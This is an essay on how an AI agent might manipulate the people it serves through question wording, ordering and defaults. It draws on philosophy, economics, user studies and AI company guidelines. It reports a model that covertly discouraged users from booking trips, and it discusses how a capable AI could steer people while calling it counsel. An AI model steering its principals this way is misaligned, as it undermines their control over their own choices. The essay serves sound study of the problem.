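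In a comment on Armstrong's post, Jan Kulveit wrote that manipulation is hard to separate even from "just asking the human about preferences". He pictures a mind as a collection of parts with different preferences, so a question can manipulate someone by drawing attention to some parts and not others, without causing any false beliefs. He considers this subtler than manipulation through misunderstanding, which testing how well the person predicts events might detect. He thinks the problem has no fully general solution, but tentatively suggests learning a rough model of what people approve of and using it to restrict which questions and explanations an AI may use.

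Prince may well both hate clutter and be bored with the walls, and each of Cora's questions brings out only one of those feelings. *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* makes a similar point about a cooking assistant. If a person only ranks the dinners that the assistant has cooked, his tastes probably won't shift much. He may settle for lasagne because the assistant never manages to make a pizza, but he would still choose pizza if it were available. Once he and the assistant cook together and it can ask clarifying questions, it has many more ways to influence him.

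### Free will and the parts of a mind

Byrnes argues that definitions of manipulation keep failing because people intuitively treat a person's will as the place where a chain of causes begins. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the press seems to originate in Bob's will, with Ahmed as his instrument. If nobody has interfered, the press seems to originate in Ahmed's own will. In his account, people call someone manipulated when their action seems to originate in another person's will, and the ideas of empowerment and corrigibility rest on the same intuition.

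But even Ahmed's deepest wishes have causes, in his biology, his upbringing and his circumstances. The better an agent can predict him, the less sense it makes to ask whether an action came from him or from whatever shaped him. Byrnes therefore doubts that a very capable AI would keep using the concept in its planning. People with a talent for influencing others mostly use it and call it inspiration or leadership, and Byrnes expects that an AI could likewise tell itself that it was giving helpful counsel.

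Several readers thought that Byrnes had discarded too much. One described deception, without mentioning free will, as one agent telling another something false that predictably leads the second to act for the first agent's ends instead of its own. Another pointed out that control theory can describe a system as steering towards a target, as a thermostat steers towards a temperature, without treating the steering as uncaused. Byrnes agreed that a precise concept could share much with the muddled everyday one. But he claims that people shouldn't assume that such a concept exists, whereas they can safely assume that some definition of a sock exists.

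The thermostat reply covers the case of Bob and Ahmed because Ahmed had an aim before Bob lied to him, but it doesn't obviously cover a person whose aim is still forming. Byrnes makes a related point about Demski's earlier idea of "Vingean agency", which treats something as an agent if an observer can predict what it will achieve more easily than how it will do so. If an AI brainwashed someone into loving paperclips and he then devised a brilliant plan to make them, he would still be an agent in this sense.

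In the first comment on the post, John Wentworth gives what he considers the best argument that a real concept of non-manipulation exists. General intelligence seems to work by dividing problems into smaller ones and passing these to parts of the same mind. One part could often do its job better by taking over another. For example, the part working on drying a sweater could seize the attention that another part needs for choosing an outfit. A mind whose parts did this constantly would be unable to solve complicated problems. Since powerful general intelligence is possible, there must be some way for the parts to work without manipulating one another, and Wentworth guesses that very different minds would converge on the same one. He concedes that the argument doesn't show what that way is.

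Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't have such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater still has the evening's plans at the back of his mind, and they influence what he does. Wentworth answered that people do get caught up in a small task and forget what it was for, so the protection is imperfect at best. Another commenter suggested that a part might be safe because it works on a narrow problem. The options for a part that plans a trip to the shop include "turn left at the light" but not "brainwash myself to want only to go to the shop".

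Even if Wentworth is right, his solution may not help Prince. The parts of a mind get their goals from the larger task, so one part manipulates another if it diverts the other from a goal it already has. But nobody gives Prince a goal for his hall. Byrnes makes a similar point about an AI that wants only paperclips, which can clearly define manipulation as being made to stop wanting them. People are still finding out what they want, and they object to manipulation partly because of how someone has interfered with that process.

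### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers have mostly tried to define manipulation between people without relying on the idea of an uncaused will. Robert Noggle sorts their definitions into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

According to the first family of definitions, a manipulator bypasses a person's capacity to think. This fits subliminal messages and the autocomplete suggestions that shifted people's opinions without their noticing. But many innocent ways of influencing people also involve little thought on their part, such as dressing well for an interview. A manipulator can also use sound arguments. For example, Cora might give Prince an accurate account of the damp only because she would rather not paint.

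Noggle himself defends a trickery account, on which a manipulator tries to get someone to make what the manipulator considers a mistake, such as a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or attention to the wrong thing. Cora manipulates Prince if she thinks the walls are fine and asks about them to distract him from the clutter, but not if she asks because she thinks they deserve attention, even if she is wrong. An observer who hears only the question can't tell which has occurred. The account also implies that conspiracy theorists who sincerely believe their theories aren't manipulating the people they try to convince.

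A pressure account places manipulation between persuasion and coercion. The manipulator makes refusing unpleasant, but not so unpleasant that the person has no real choice. This account covers pestering, and it covers "I take it you want the place tidied, shall I begin?", which Prince can turn down only by contradicting her. It doesn't cover a default or a well-chosen order of questions, which make one answer easy without making the others unpleasant.

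Michael Klenk has proposed a different test, which bears on the idea of an agent with no stake. He thinks manipulators are careless. They choose a method of influence because it works, and don't care whether it helps the other person see their own reasons. An agent that was indifferent to everything in Prince's mind could be careless in this way. Klenk's account therefore fits better with the suggestion that an agent should care whether people understand their reasons and be indifferent only to what they decide.

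Applying any of these accounts to a machine raises the question of what the machine intends. In 2023 Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and Krueger reviewed definitions of manipulation for AI systems and found that they depend on four things: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert and whether it does harm. The model in the flight-booking experiment had an incentive to put users off, did so covertly and left some of them without a trip they wanted. It is much harder to establish whether the model intended any of this when it asked about the weather in New York, and a definition that required intent might not count its behavior as manipulation.

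## Whether any way of asking can be neutral

Designers would have less need to define manipulation if Cora could ask her questions without favouring any answer. The best-known argument that nobody can do this comes from the debate about nudges. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could start the line with the food she thinks is best for them, use a random order, start with whatever would make them as obese as possible, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. If the order helps to determine what customers choose, there may be no fact about what they would choose on their own, so the last policy may not be as neutral as it sounds.

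Sunstein and Thaler conclude that a kind of paternalism is unavoidable. A cafeteria director has to put the food in some order, so they think she should choose one that makes her customers better off and leave them free to take anything they like.

### Must a question influence its answer?

The argument rests on two claims, that every choice reaches people in some form and that the form affects what they choose. The first is hard to dispute. If Cora mentions tidying and painting, she has to mention one of them first. If she tidies without asking, she avoids offering the choice but makes tidying the default.

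The way a question is asked affects some choices but not others. Sunstein and Thaler's most striking evidence of an effect comes from researchers who were trying to ask neutrally. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes wanted to know how much people would pay for safer roads. They showed each person a sum, asked whether that person would definitely pay it, and raised or lowered it to find the least and the most the person might pay. Someone had warned them that the opening sum might influence the answers, so they started some people at £25 and others at £75, hoping to find little difference. For a cut of 4 in 100,000 in the yearly risk of death, the maximum from people who started at £25 was £149, which was lower than the minimum of £232 from people who started at £75.

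Hardly anyone has a price in mind for something unfamiliar, so the way a question is asked can influence the answer. It has less influence on more familiar matters. Sunstein and Thaler accept, for example, that no framing of a pension plan would get most workers to save 99% of their pay. The form of a question matters within the range where a person has no firm view, and that range differs between people and subjects.

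Gregory Mitchell, a law professor, objected in 2005 that people can overcome these effects, for instance when asked to give reasons for their choice. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, reply that attention is limited. In their example, posters and staff urge a student to think about his lunch, and he does so until exams and friends distract him and the layout affects his choice again. If Cora asks her principals for reasons, arguing for an answer could also strengthen their preference for it, as in the choice-blindness experiments, even if her own wording produced that answer.

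### Unavoidable influence and deliberate steering

Even if Cora can't avoid influencing Prince, that doesn't mean she may steer him. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that deliberately shaping people's choices, even for their own good, reduces their control over their own evaluations. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes them calling this "alarmingly intrusive". An accidental layout affects people too, but nobody uses it to exercise power over them. Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, answers the related objection that the planner substitutes his judgement for theirs.

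Till Grüne-Yanoff points out that a government can influence people's choices without being paternalistic if it decides that improving those choices is not its job. In *Old wine in new casks*, he adds that the ideas of welfare behind nudging don't respect the subjectivity or plurality of people's values. The economist Robert Sugden denies that incoherent preferences justify paternalism. He would judge an arrangement by the opportunities it gives people to get whatever they turn out to want. On that view, Cora doesn't have to work out what Prince really wants, but she should make it easy for him to ask for something else, now or later.

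Ivanković and Moles agree that paternalism and nudging are avoidable, but they think the line between accidental and deliberate influence fades when the person in charge can predict the effects of every option. In their example, a cafeteria manager named Carolyn knows roughly what people will eat under each available layout, including the one she inherited. She loses her job after a customer accuses her of manipulating him, and untrained staff then recreate her layout by accident. Her successor, James, who is equally expert, sees what the layout will lead people to choose and is happy to leave it alone. Ivanković and Moles argue that the customer has as much reason to complain about James as about Carolyn. The customer has a better complaint against a novice who knows the effect of only one layout and tries it out, because the novice could have refrained.

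If Cora can predict how Prince will respond to each wording, she is in Carolyn's position, and she can't justify a question just by saying it's the usual way to ask. But the argument shows only that leaving things alone isn't automatically blameless, and Ivanković and Moles say it doesn't settle which way to steer people. Sunstein and Thaler would have Cora pick the wording that is best for Prince, but a purely corrigible agent has no view of its own about what is best for him.

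### Five meanings of "neutral"

People who disagree about whether a question can be neutral may have different things in mind:

- Frame-independence: the person gives the same answer under every frame.
- Balance: no option gets an advantage on average.
- Disinterest: the asker gains nothing from one answer rather than another.
- Non-disturbance: the person's wants stay as they would have been if nobody had asked.
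- Approval: the person approves of how they were asked.

Whether an answer is frame-independent depends mostly on the person being asked. If Prince has tripped over the clutter in his hall for months, he will complain about it however Cora asks. If he has no settled view about paint, his answer will depend on how she words the question. She could help him form a view by leaving paint samples on the wall until his answer stops varying with the wording. But he would then care about paint in a way he wouldn't have if she had left him alone, so she would gain frame-independence by giving up non-disturbance.

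Cora can achieve balance by tossing a coin to decide which job to mention first. Over many conversations this favours neither job, but Prince has only one conversation, and one job comes first in it. Random presentation isn't always possible. Ivanković and Moles doubt that a doctor could randomize how she describes a diagnosis. They also imagine a cafeteria layout that promotes iron-enriched food, which is good for most customers but dangerous for those with a rare illness. A director who excludes that layout from the random draw is already judging what is good for people. Balance can also conflict with approval, since Prince may find it silly that Cora won't start with her best guess.

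Designers can make an agent disinterested by compensating it for whatever it loses when its goal changes, as in the indifference methods. But an agent with nothing to gain may still always mention tidying first out of habit, and if order matters, its questions will be unbalanced. An agent that wanted to tidy could also ask balanced questions if its designers had the order set by a coin flip.

A question leaves a person's wants undisturbed if it only reveals what he already wanted. Saying nothing also leaves them undisturbed, but Prince may not approve of silence. If he tells Cora to surprise him with ideas for the house, she can't do as he asks and also keep his wants as they were. It is also unclear why the wants he would have had if she hadn't asked deserve protection. *Libertarian paternalism and the problem of preference architecture* points out that people's social environment shapes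 their ends as well as their choices. If Prince's taste in halls comes from advertisements, leaving it undisturbed preserves the advertisers' influence.

Cora can ask Prince how he likes to be asked, so that he approves of the method. He might say, "Tell me what you'd do and I'll say if I hate it." But that method favors her proposal over the alternatives, so her question would no longer be balanced. He might also have approved of a different method if she had worded her question about methods differently.

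All five kinds of neutrality can hold at once. Prince might firmly dislike clutter, and Cora might have no stake in his reply, toss a coin for the order and speak in a manner he has chosen. His answer would then be the same however she framed the question, because he had already made up his mind. But she is asking because she doesn't know whether he has.

### Preferences that survive every frame

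Some economists accept that frames affect choices and ask what an observer can still learn from them. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, describe a choice by the set of options, *A*, and the frame, *f*. The function c(A, f) gives the option that the person picks. In their model, a person's choices rank *x* above *y* if

c({x, y}, f) = x for every frame f

Prince's choices therefore rank tidying above painting only if he picks tidying no matter which job Cora mentions first and which she treats as the default. If he picks tidying under one frame and painting under another, his choices rank neither job above the other.

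Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, set a stricter test. They rank *x* above *y* if the person never picks *y* when *x* is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on offer. In an example based on an experiment, someone picks strawberry jam over any other single flavour, but takes nothing when he faces thirty flavours. Bernheim and Rangel count both the jam and nothing as possibly best for him, because some of his choices support each. They prove that no other rule ranks more pairs of options without sometimes overruling a choice the person made.

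Both tests depend on what counts as a frame. If every circumstance were part of the option, no two choices would conflict, and nobody could learn anything from them. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that a feature belongs to the option if it would stay the same when somebody else made the choice for the person. A red car is still red when someone else picks it, but the moment at which the person would have chosen it no longer means the same thing. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* objects that frames can matter to welfare in their own right. Prince might end up with the same tidy house whether he was asked in a friendly way or in a way that made him ashamed of its state, and still care how he was asked.

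Looking only at choices across frames can also hide a real preference. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone who takes the first good-enough option on a list. Every good-enough option comes first in some order, so he appears indifferent between them. But he may like some better, and a planner who knew his favourites would help him by listing them first. He would often do worse under a random order, even though it is balanced.

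### What seventy and fifty reveal

Suppose 100 people choose between tidying and painting, with tidying listed first, and 70 pick tidying. Another 100 people, assigned at random, see tidying listed second, and 50 pick it. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to interpret such results even though each person answered only once.

They assume that anyone who would give the same answer under both orders really prefers that answer. They also assume that order never pushes anyone the other way, so that listing tidying first never puts a person off it. The people who picked tidying when it came second would then have picked it first as well, so 50 in every 100 always want tidying. The people who picked painting when tidying came first would have picked painting either way, so 30 never want tidying. The other 20 follow the order. Among the 80 with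 a consistent answer, the share who want tidying is

50 / (50 + 30) = 62.5%

Mixing the two orders evenly would give 60%, because it adds ten of the order-followers to each side. Goldin and Reck note that random wording pulls a result towards one half in this way, which can change the outcome of a vote that requires more than a simple majority. Suppose a proposal needs two-thirds of the vote, and 56 of 100 voters always support it, 24 always oppose it and 20 follow the wording. Among the voters with a consistent view, 70% are in favour, which is enough to pass. Randomly assigning the wording gives 56 + 10 = 66%, just short of the threshold.

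The choices don't show what the 20 order-followers prefer. The share of the whole group that wants tidying is 50% if all 20 prefer paint, 70% if all 20 prefer tidying, and 62.5% if they resemble the other 80. They may also have no preference, which would leave only 80 preferences to count.

Goldin and Reck use pension records to show how much depends on this guess. In 1998 an American company began to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out, and participation rose from 49% to 86%. About 63% of employees would have made the same choice under either rule, and 78% of these preferred to enrol. Assuming the remaining employees were like consistent colleagues of the same age, sex, race and pay, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71% of them preferred to enrol. The estimate fell to 56% when they assumed instead that people followed the default because the decision mattered little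 to them.

It is much less clear what people want if order can push them either way. Some may pick whatever they heard last, and up to 30 in every 100 could do this without changing the totals. If 30 do, then 20 always pick tidying, 50 pick whatever comes first, and nobody consistently picks paint. The share who actually prefer tidying could then be anything from 20% to 100%.

Cora has only one Prince. Suppose listing an option first can only make him more likely to pick it. If he picks tidying when she lists it second, she knows he would have picked it in either order. If he picks it when she lists it first, the chance that he would have picked it in either order is 50 in 70, or about 71%. She could ask him again with the order reversed, but Goldin and Reck point out that the order in which people see the two frames can affect their answers too.

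### When the order of questions decides

Even if the wording of each question is harmless, the order of the questions can determine the result. Suppose Prince compares three jobs on cost, how much they would improve the look of the house, and how little they would disrupt his week. On cost, tidying is best, then paint, then new furniture. On looks, paint is best, then furniture, then tidying. On disruption, furniture is best, then tidying, then paint. Between any two jobs, he prefers the one that is better on two of the three counts. He therefore prefers tidying to paint, paint to furniture, and furniture to tidying.

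Cora asks him to choose between two jobs, drops the loser and compares the winner with the job she held back:

| First question | Prince picks | Job held back | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying or paint? | Tidying | Furniture | Furniture |
| Paint or furniture? | Paint | Tidying | Tidying |
| Furniture or tidying? | Furniture | Paint | Paint |

The job she asks about last always wins. Prince gives the same answer to each question however she phrases it, and she says nothing false or slanted. If she wanted to paint, she could just ask about the other two jobs first. Rolling a die to choose the first question would give each job an equal one-in-three chance, but the die would then decide which job gets done.

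Bernheim and Rangel show that P\* can't form a circle if the person also chooses from all the options together. Suppose Prince never took paint when tidying was available, never took furniture when paint was available, and never took tidying when furniture was available. If he had to choose from all three, these statements would rule out every option. Since he does take something, at least one must be false. In their example, a person whose pairwise choices form a circle picks one option from the full set, and that option counts as the only best one there.

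So Cora could offer Prince all three jobs at once and treat his answer as final. That works if he has a definite choice from the full list. But the list also has an order, which may affect his choice. And if he picks tidying from the three, he would still choose furniture over tidying if she offered only those two. Bernheim and Rangel's test counts both jobs as possibly best when they are the only two on offer.

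### Several principals

The same circle can appear in a group whose members all have orderly preferences. In a household where one person cares only about cost, another only about looks and a third only about disruption, majorities of two to one could prefer tidying to paint, paint to furniture, and furniture to tidying. If Cora has them vote on two jobs at a time, the order she chooses decides which job wins.

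In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey analyzed majority votes on options that vary in two or more respects, such as how much to spend and how long the work should take. He assumed that each voter has an ideal combination and prefers options closer to it. He proved that an agenda setter can lead the group from any option to any other through a series of votes, unless some option ties or beats every other, which is rare. The group can even end up with an option that every voter likes less than the one it started with.

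A simpler example shows how a series of majority votes can end so far from where it began. Three people share 12 hours of Cora's time, and each wants as many hours as possible for his own room. They begin with 4 hours each. Cora proposes 5, 5 and 2, and the first and second people vote for it. She then proposes 6, 0 and 6, which the first and third prefer. Finally she proposes 0, 1 and 11, which the second and third prefer, so the third person ends up with 11 of the 12 hours.

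McKelvey's agenda setter has to know the voters' preferences, and the voters have to vote on each proposal without anticipating later ones. If the first person in the example had foreseen the last proposal, he would have kept his 5 hours and voted against the offer of 6. Cora's power over a household therefore grows as she gets to know its members, and shrinks if they can predict what she will ask next.

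### Neutrality by degrees

An agent that can't be neutral in every sense might still come closer to neutrality. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) defend this aim for political questions in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that every answer takes a position, even a centrist one, that silence helps whichever side is already stronger, and that the ideal of neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance. They also argue that no one can reliably check whether an answer was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intention behind it is hidden. In AI, they add, training data and human raters are further sources of bias, and a model could be neutral on average but slanted in a particular conversation because its replies vary.

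Fisher and colleagues allow that narrower kinds of neutrality may be possible, such as justifying political principles without claiming that one way of life is better than another. For the rest, they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways of approximating it:

| Applies to | Approximation | What happens | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
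| One reply | Refusal | The system declines to answer | People may not get information they need |
| One reply | Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering | A bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| One reply | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| One reply | Output transparency | It labels its reply as biased | The reply can still sway people |
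| One system | Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | It ignores what a particular user needs |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own bias | It may reinforce that bias |
| One system | System transparency | Its developers publish its biases | The biases remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among systems with different biases | Conflicting answers can confuse people |

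Some of these approximations are incompatible with each other. Under uniform neutrality, a liberal and a conservative who ask the same question get the same reply, while under reflective neutrality they get different ones. Others have the same problems as Cora. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and the system avoids the question by stating that the current share is 30%, the user may take 30% to be the right amount. Prince might likewise take a job to be the right one because Cora calls it "the usual". If she offers him every reasonable job instead, she still has to decide which jobs are reasonable and which to mention first.

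Fisher and colleagues also tested which approximations language models used in their replies. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of its replies about universal human rights, where Fisher and colleagues thought it should simply have answered. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. GPT-4o also classified the replies, and in a small check it agreed with human judges about 75% of the time. Still, as the human rights result illustrates, somebody has to decide which questions deserve a balanced answer, and whoever decides is taking a position too.

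A sceptic might object that if no neutral point exists, no reply can be nearer to it than another. Fisher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by rating the eight techniques for approximating neutrality on five qualities: usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. None does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest and fails only on the user's control, but that is the most serious failure for an agent whose purpose is to keep its principal in control. Cora's designers can likewise make the order of her questions more random or her stake in the answers smaller, and can measure their progress on each. But they have no common scale for judging how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

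## Ways of asking that reduce influence

Cora can't be neutral in every sense at once, but she can use procedures that each reduce one kind of influence. Much of the evidence for these procedures comes from surveys and consumer research, so it only indirectly supports their use by an AI agent.

### Opening the conversation

Cora could start with an open question, such as "What did you have in mind?", before she lists any jobs. That way, her list is less likely to steer the answer. In a study published in 1987, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Only 2.4% named one of four rarely mentioned problems, such as the quality of public schools. When the researchers listed those four and said people could name a different one if they preferred, 60% picked from the list.

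Open questions also influence answers, by favouring whatever comes to mind first. In another of Schuman and Scott's experiments, about 1% of people named the invention of the computer when asked an open question about the most important event or change of the past half-century, but about 30% chose it from a list. The open question had probably made people think of wars and politics. Open questions are also harder to answer, and someone with no clear idea may say only "I don't know, just nicer". Cora would then need to offer a list, but she could still keep track of which ideas came from Prince and which were her own.

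When she does offer a list, she has to accept "neither" and "no preference" as answers. "Neither" lets Prince reject her list, and "no preference" means he doesn't have to invent a preference to be polite. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues published a survey that asked people in Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act, which didn't exist. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

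But a "no opinion" option also attracts people who have a view and don't want to make the effort to work it out, as Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued in 2002. If Prince says he doesn't mind, Cora may miss a real preference, and she still has to pick a job. She should then tell him which one she picked, because she made the choice for him.

Randomizing the order of the options can't protect Prince from the influence of that order within a single conversation, and it means Cora can't choose to put her best guess first. But it is easy to do, and it lets her designers see how much the order matters.

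She can check whether her wording affected his answer by asking again in a different way. Suppose she asks on Monday which job he would like done, and on Thursday which one he would miss more if she never did it. If his answers conflict, she tells him instead of acting on the one that suits her. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir tested something similar in 2003 by giving people both versions of standard framing problems. People who enjoy thinking hard gave more consistent answers, but the version they saw first influenced them as much as it did anyone else. Some people probably remember their first answer and stick to it.

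A second question can miss some people whose answers depend on the order of the options. In the earlier example of 100 people choosing between tidying and painting, 20 follow the order. If half of those 20 repeat their first answer when Cora reverses the order, she will find ten people who contradict themselves. The other 90 will look settled, although ten of them aren't. The second question also takes more of Prince's time, and hearing about a contradiction may push him to form a preference just to resolve it.

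### How closely people check the reply

Several other procedures rely on Prince to notice when Cora has misunderstood him. A recent experiment suggests that asking him questions makes him less likely to check. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each made three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half of the people got the assistant's reply immediately, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

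Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the instructions left open. For the lock, installation had to happen within a week, but participants could choose between fitting it themselves and paying someone. The assistant asked about two of the three parts and followed the answers. For the third, it picked a preference at random. Each person saw three replies, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, a reply might respect someone's wish to fit the lock himself but recommend a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive.

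| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the mistake in a faulty reply | 38% | 30% (not significant) |
| Asked for a change out of personal preference | 19% | 11% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they didn't trust the assistant significantly more. They caught mistakes least often in the parts they had discussed. When the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, they accepted 60% of replies and named the mistake in 23%. When it was in the other part, they accepted 43% and named the mistake in 37%.

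Zheng and colleagues measured how closely people checked replies and how readily they accepted them. They didn't measure preference change, since they didn't record what anyone wanted before the questions or ask again later. Requests for a different option probably dropped because the options fit better, since the assistant had to guess preferences it hadn't asked about. But requests would also have dropped if choosing an option made people more attached to it, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Each question also offered only two options, with no "neither". Someone buying earbuds had to say whether he cared more that they couldn't fall off or that they fit in a pocket, even if he cared mostly about the sound.

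The scenarios were imaginary, so people might check more carefully when they have to live with the result. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should check its own work more closely on the subjects it has asked about, tell the user which requirements it has checked, and perhaps ask him afterwards to compare the plan with his requirements. They warn that only marking a subject as "covered" could make people check even less. For example, if Prince tells Cora he wants a calm hall, he may see that her plan is calm and overlook that it exceeds his budget.

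### Stating a guess and starting small

Cora might say, "I think you mean tidying, because you complained about the clutter last week. Have I got that right?" This makes her influence visible and lets Prince dispute her reason as well as her conclusion. But it also makes her guess a starting point that he has to argue against.

Telling people about an influence doesn't seem to weaken it very much. George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in 2015 with hypothetical forms about end-of-life medical care. Some people were told that the form had a default that might affect their choice, and the default still affected their choices about as much. Telling people about the assistant's bias also made no difference in the autocomplete experiments. Cora should therefore ask her open question first and offer her guess only after Prince has had a chance to answer. He can then use her reasons to correct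 her, even if they also sway him.

Reversible first steps limit the damage from a wrong guess and let Prince react to a real change instead of a description. They may also leave his preferences less settled than a final choice would. In a 2002 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert, photography students kept one of two prints they had made. Those who could swap their print over the next few days ended up liking it less than those whose choice was final. This suggests that people talk themselves into liking what they can't change. If so, Prince will judge a paint sample on the wall more critically than a finished hall, which makes his judgement more useful to Cora but may leave him less content.

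As with the cleared desk, undoing a step can't undo the effect of having seen it. A reversible step also protects Prince only if he looks at it, and after a round of questions about the hall, he may not inspect the hall.

### Does reflection uncover preferences or make them?

Cora could also help Prince think through what he wants before she acts on it. The system in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) helps people do this. In the first study, 21 people watched a blue character gather apples and rubbish on a small grid with four orchards, one of which was its own. They judged whether it behaved respectfully and explained why. A language model then guessed which features they were using to decide, suggested others they might consider, and asked why these did or didn't matter. Anyone whose idea of respect had changed could revise their explanations.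 The system then asked about the example whose predicted judgement was least certain, and another model used the whole conversation to predict the person's judgements of new examples.

Its predictions were right 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective conversation. Both figures weight respectful and disrespectful behaviour equally. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The reflective version scored 65% and the other version 53%, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

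These gains don't show whether the conversation uncovered participants' views or created them, because participants gave the verdicts used to test the system after talking with it. The transcript should help predict those verdicts equally well in either case.

The interviews suggest that reflection both changed people's views and helped them express views they already had. Blair and colleagues report that the system's guesses and suggestions "actively shaped" people's definitions of respect. Several participants revised their ideas after seeing alternatives, and seven of the 21 went back through the first stage. Others kept their original views. In the car study, only one of nine participants went back, yet the improvement was no smaller. This suggests that reflection can help people express views they already have, though nine people are too few to settle the matter.

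Blair and colleagues see this shaping as a benefit because they think people in unfamiliar situations have general values and need reflection to turn these into definite preferences. That may be true, but the system still decided which features to suggest. A better test would collect people's verdicts before and after the conversation, randomize which features the system suggests to each person, and check whether people's definitions followed the suggestions. Repeating the test a month later would show whether any change had lasted.

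An agent can also learn from verdicts without suggesting any reasons. Blair and colleagues trained simple neural networks on 30 plain verdicts from each person. In the car study, the better type of network correctly predicted that person's other verdicts 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the reflective system. On respect, it was right only 59% of the time. For Prince, this would mean looking at 30 pictures of halls and saying only whether he liked each one. Cora would not suggest a theory of his taste, but he would have to do much more work, and the pictures could still influence him.

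### Choosing how to ask and who asks

Prince may object less to being influenced if he has agreed to how Cora does it. In another story about Cora, he complains that she bothers him with trivial things. She asks for a few minutes to find out how quiet he wants her to be, and waits half an hour until he is free. They agree on what she should raise at once, what can wait for a natural pause and what she should only write down. They set a time to review the arrangement.

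This reduces influence he hasn't consented to. The review matters because he can't foresee every question he might dislike. It requires another conversation, in which Cora's wording can affect what he agrees to. The story illustrates the procedure but isn't evidence that it works.

Designers could also have a separate system ask the questions, one that gains nothing from either answer. If Cora is good at tidying and bad at painting, the second system doesn't need that information. This reduces both the incentive to steer the answer and the risk of unintentional hints. Police line-ups provide some indirect evidence. Sarah Greathouse and Margaret Bull Kovera found in 2009 that witnesses picked the suspect more often when the person running the line-up knew who the suspect was, at least under conditions that encouraged guessing. For the same reason, many police forces now use an officer who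 doesn't know who the suspect is.

The second system needs more than having no stake in the choice between tidying and painting. It would have less information about Prince and about what is practical in his house, so its questions might be clumsier. Cora could also bias it by how she described the problem, and if it were a copy of the same model, it would probably phrase questions the way she does. Designers would also have to avoid rewarding it only for approval or certainty, since neither reward discourages leading questions.

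### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treated misunderstanding a task as a safety risk (OpenAI, 2025). In its example, which is similar to Prince's house example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The assistant was supposed to identify which actions depended on assumptions about what the user wanted, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added two principles for agents in September 2025. Agents should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, and they should prefer reversible approaches and disclose irreversible ones.

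The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what people intend and prefer.

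Using more context could spare people many questions, but it could also preserve the influence of an old one. If Prince said he liked "calm" rooms only because Cora had asked him to choose between warm and calm, her memory of that answer could guide every later job without anyone asking him again. An agent could reduce this risk by storing the question along with the answer.

In its February 2025 post *sharing the latest model spec*, OpenAI said the model should avoid steering users with an agenda and should work to understand their goals and clarify its assumptions. One of the five values in the 2026 version of the spec is human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

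Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude says Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when something is truly ambiguous. Waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that people can see and undo. It should be especially careful before doing anything destructive. The constitution also forbids influencing people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It says something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them.

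Both companies want a model to make reasonable assumptions on small matters and check before acting on serious ones. Their rules on steering differ, because one is about the model's purpose, or "agenda", while Anthropic's is about its methods and whether it could admit to them. Both rules cover deliberate manipulation better than careless framing, so Cora could ask a leading question and still pass. She might have no agenda when she asks which rooms feel cluttered, and she would happily tell Prince that she asked about clutter first.

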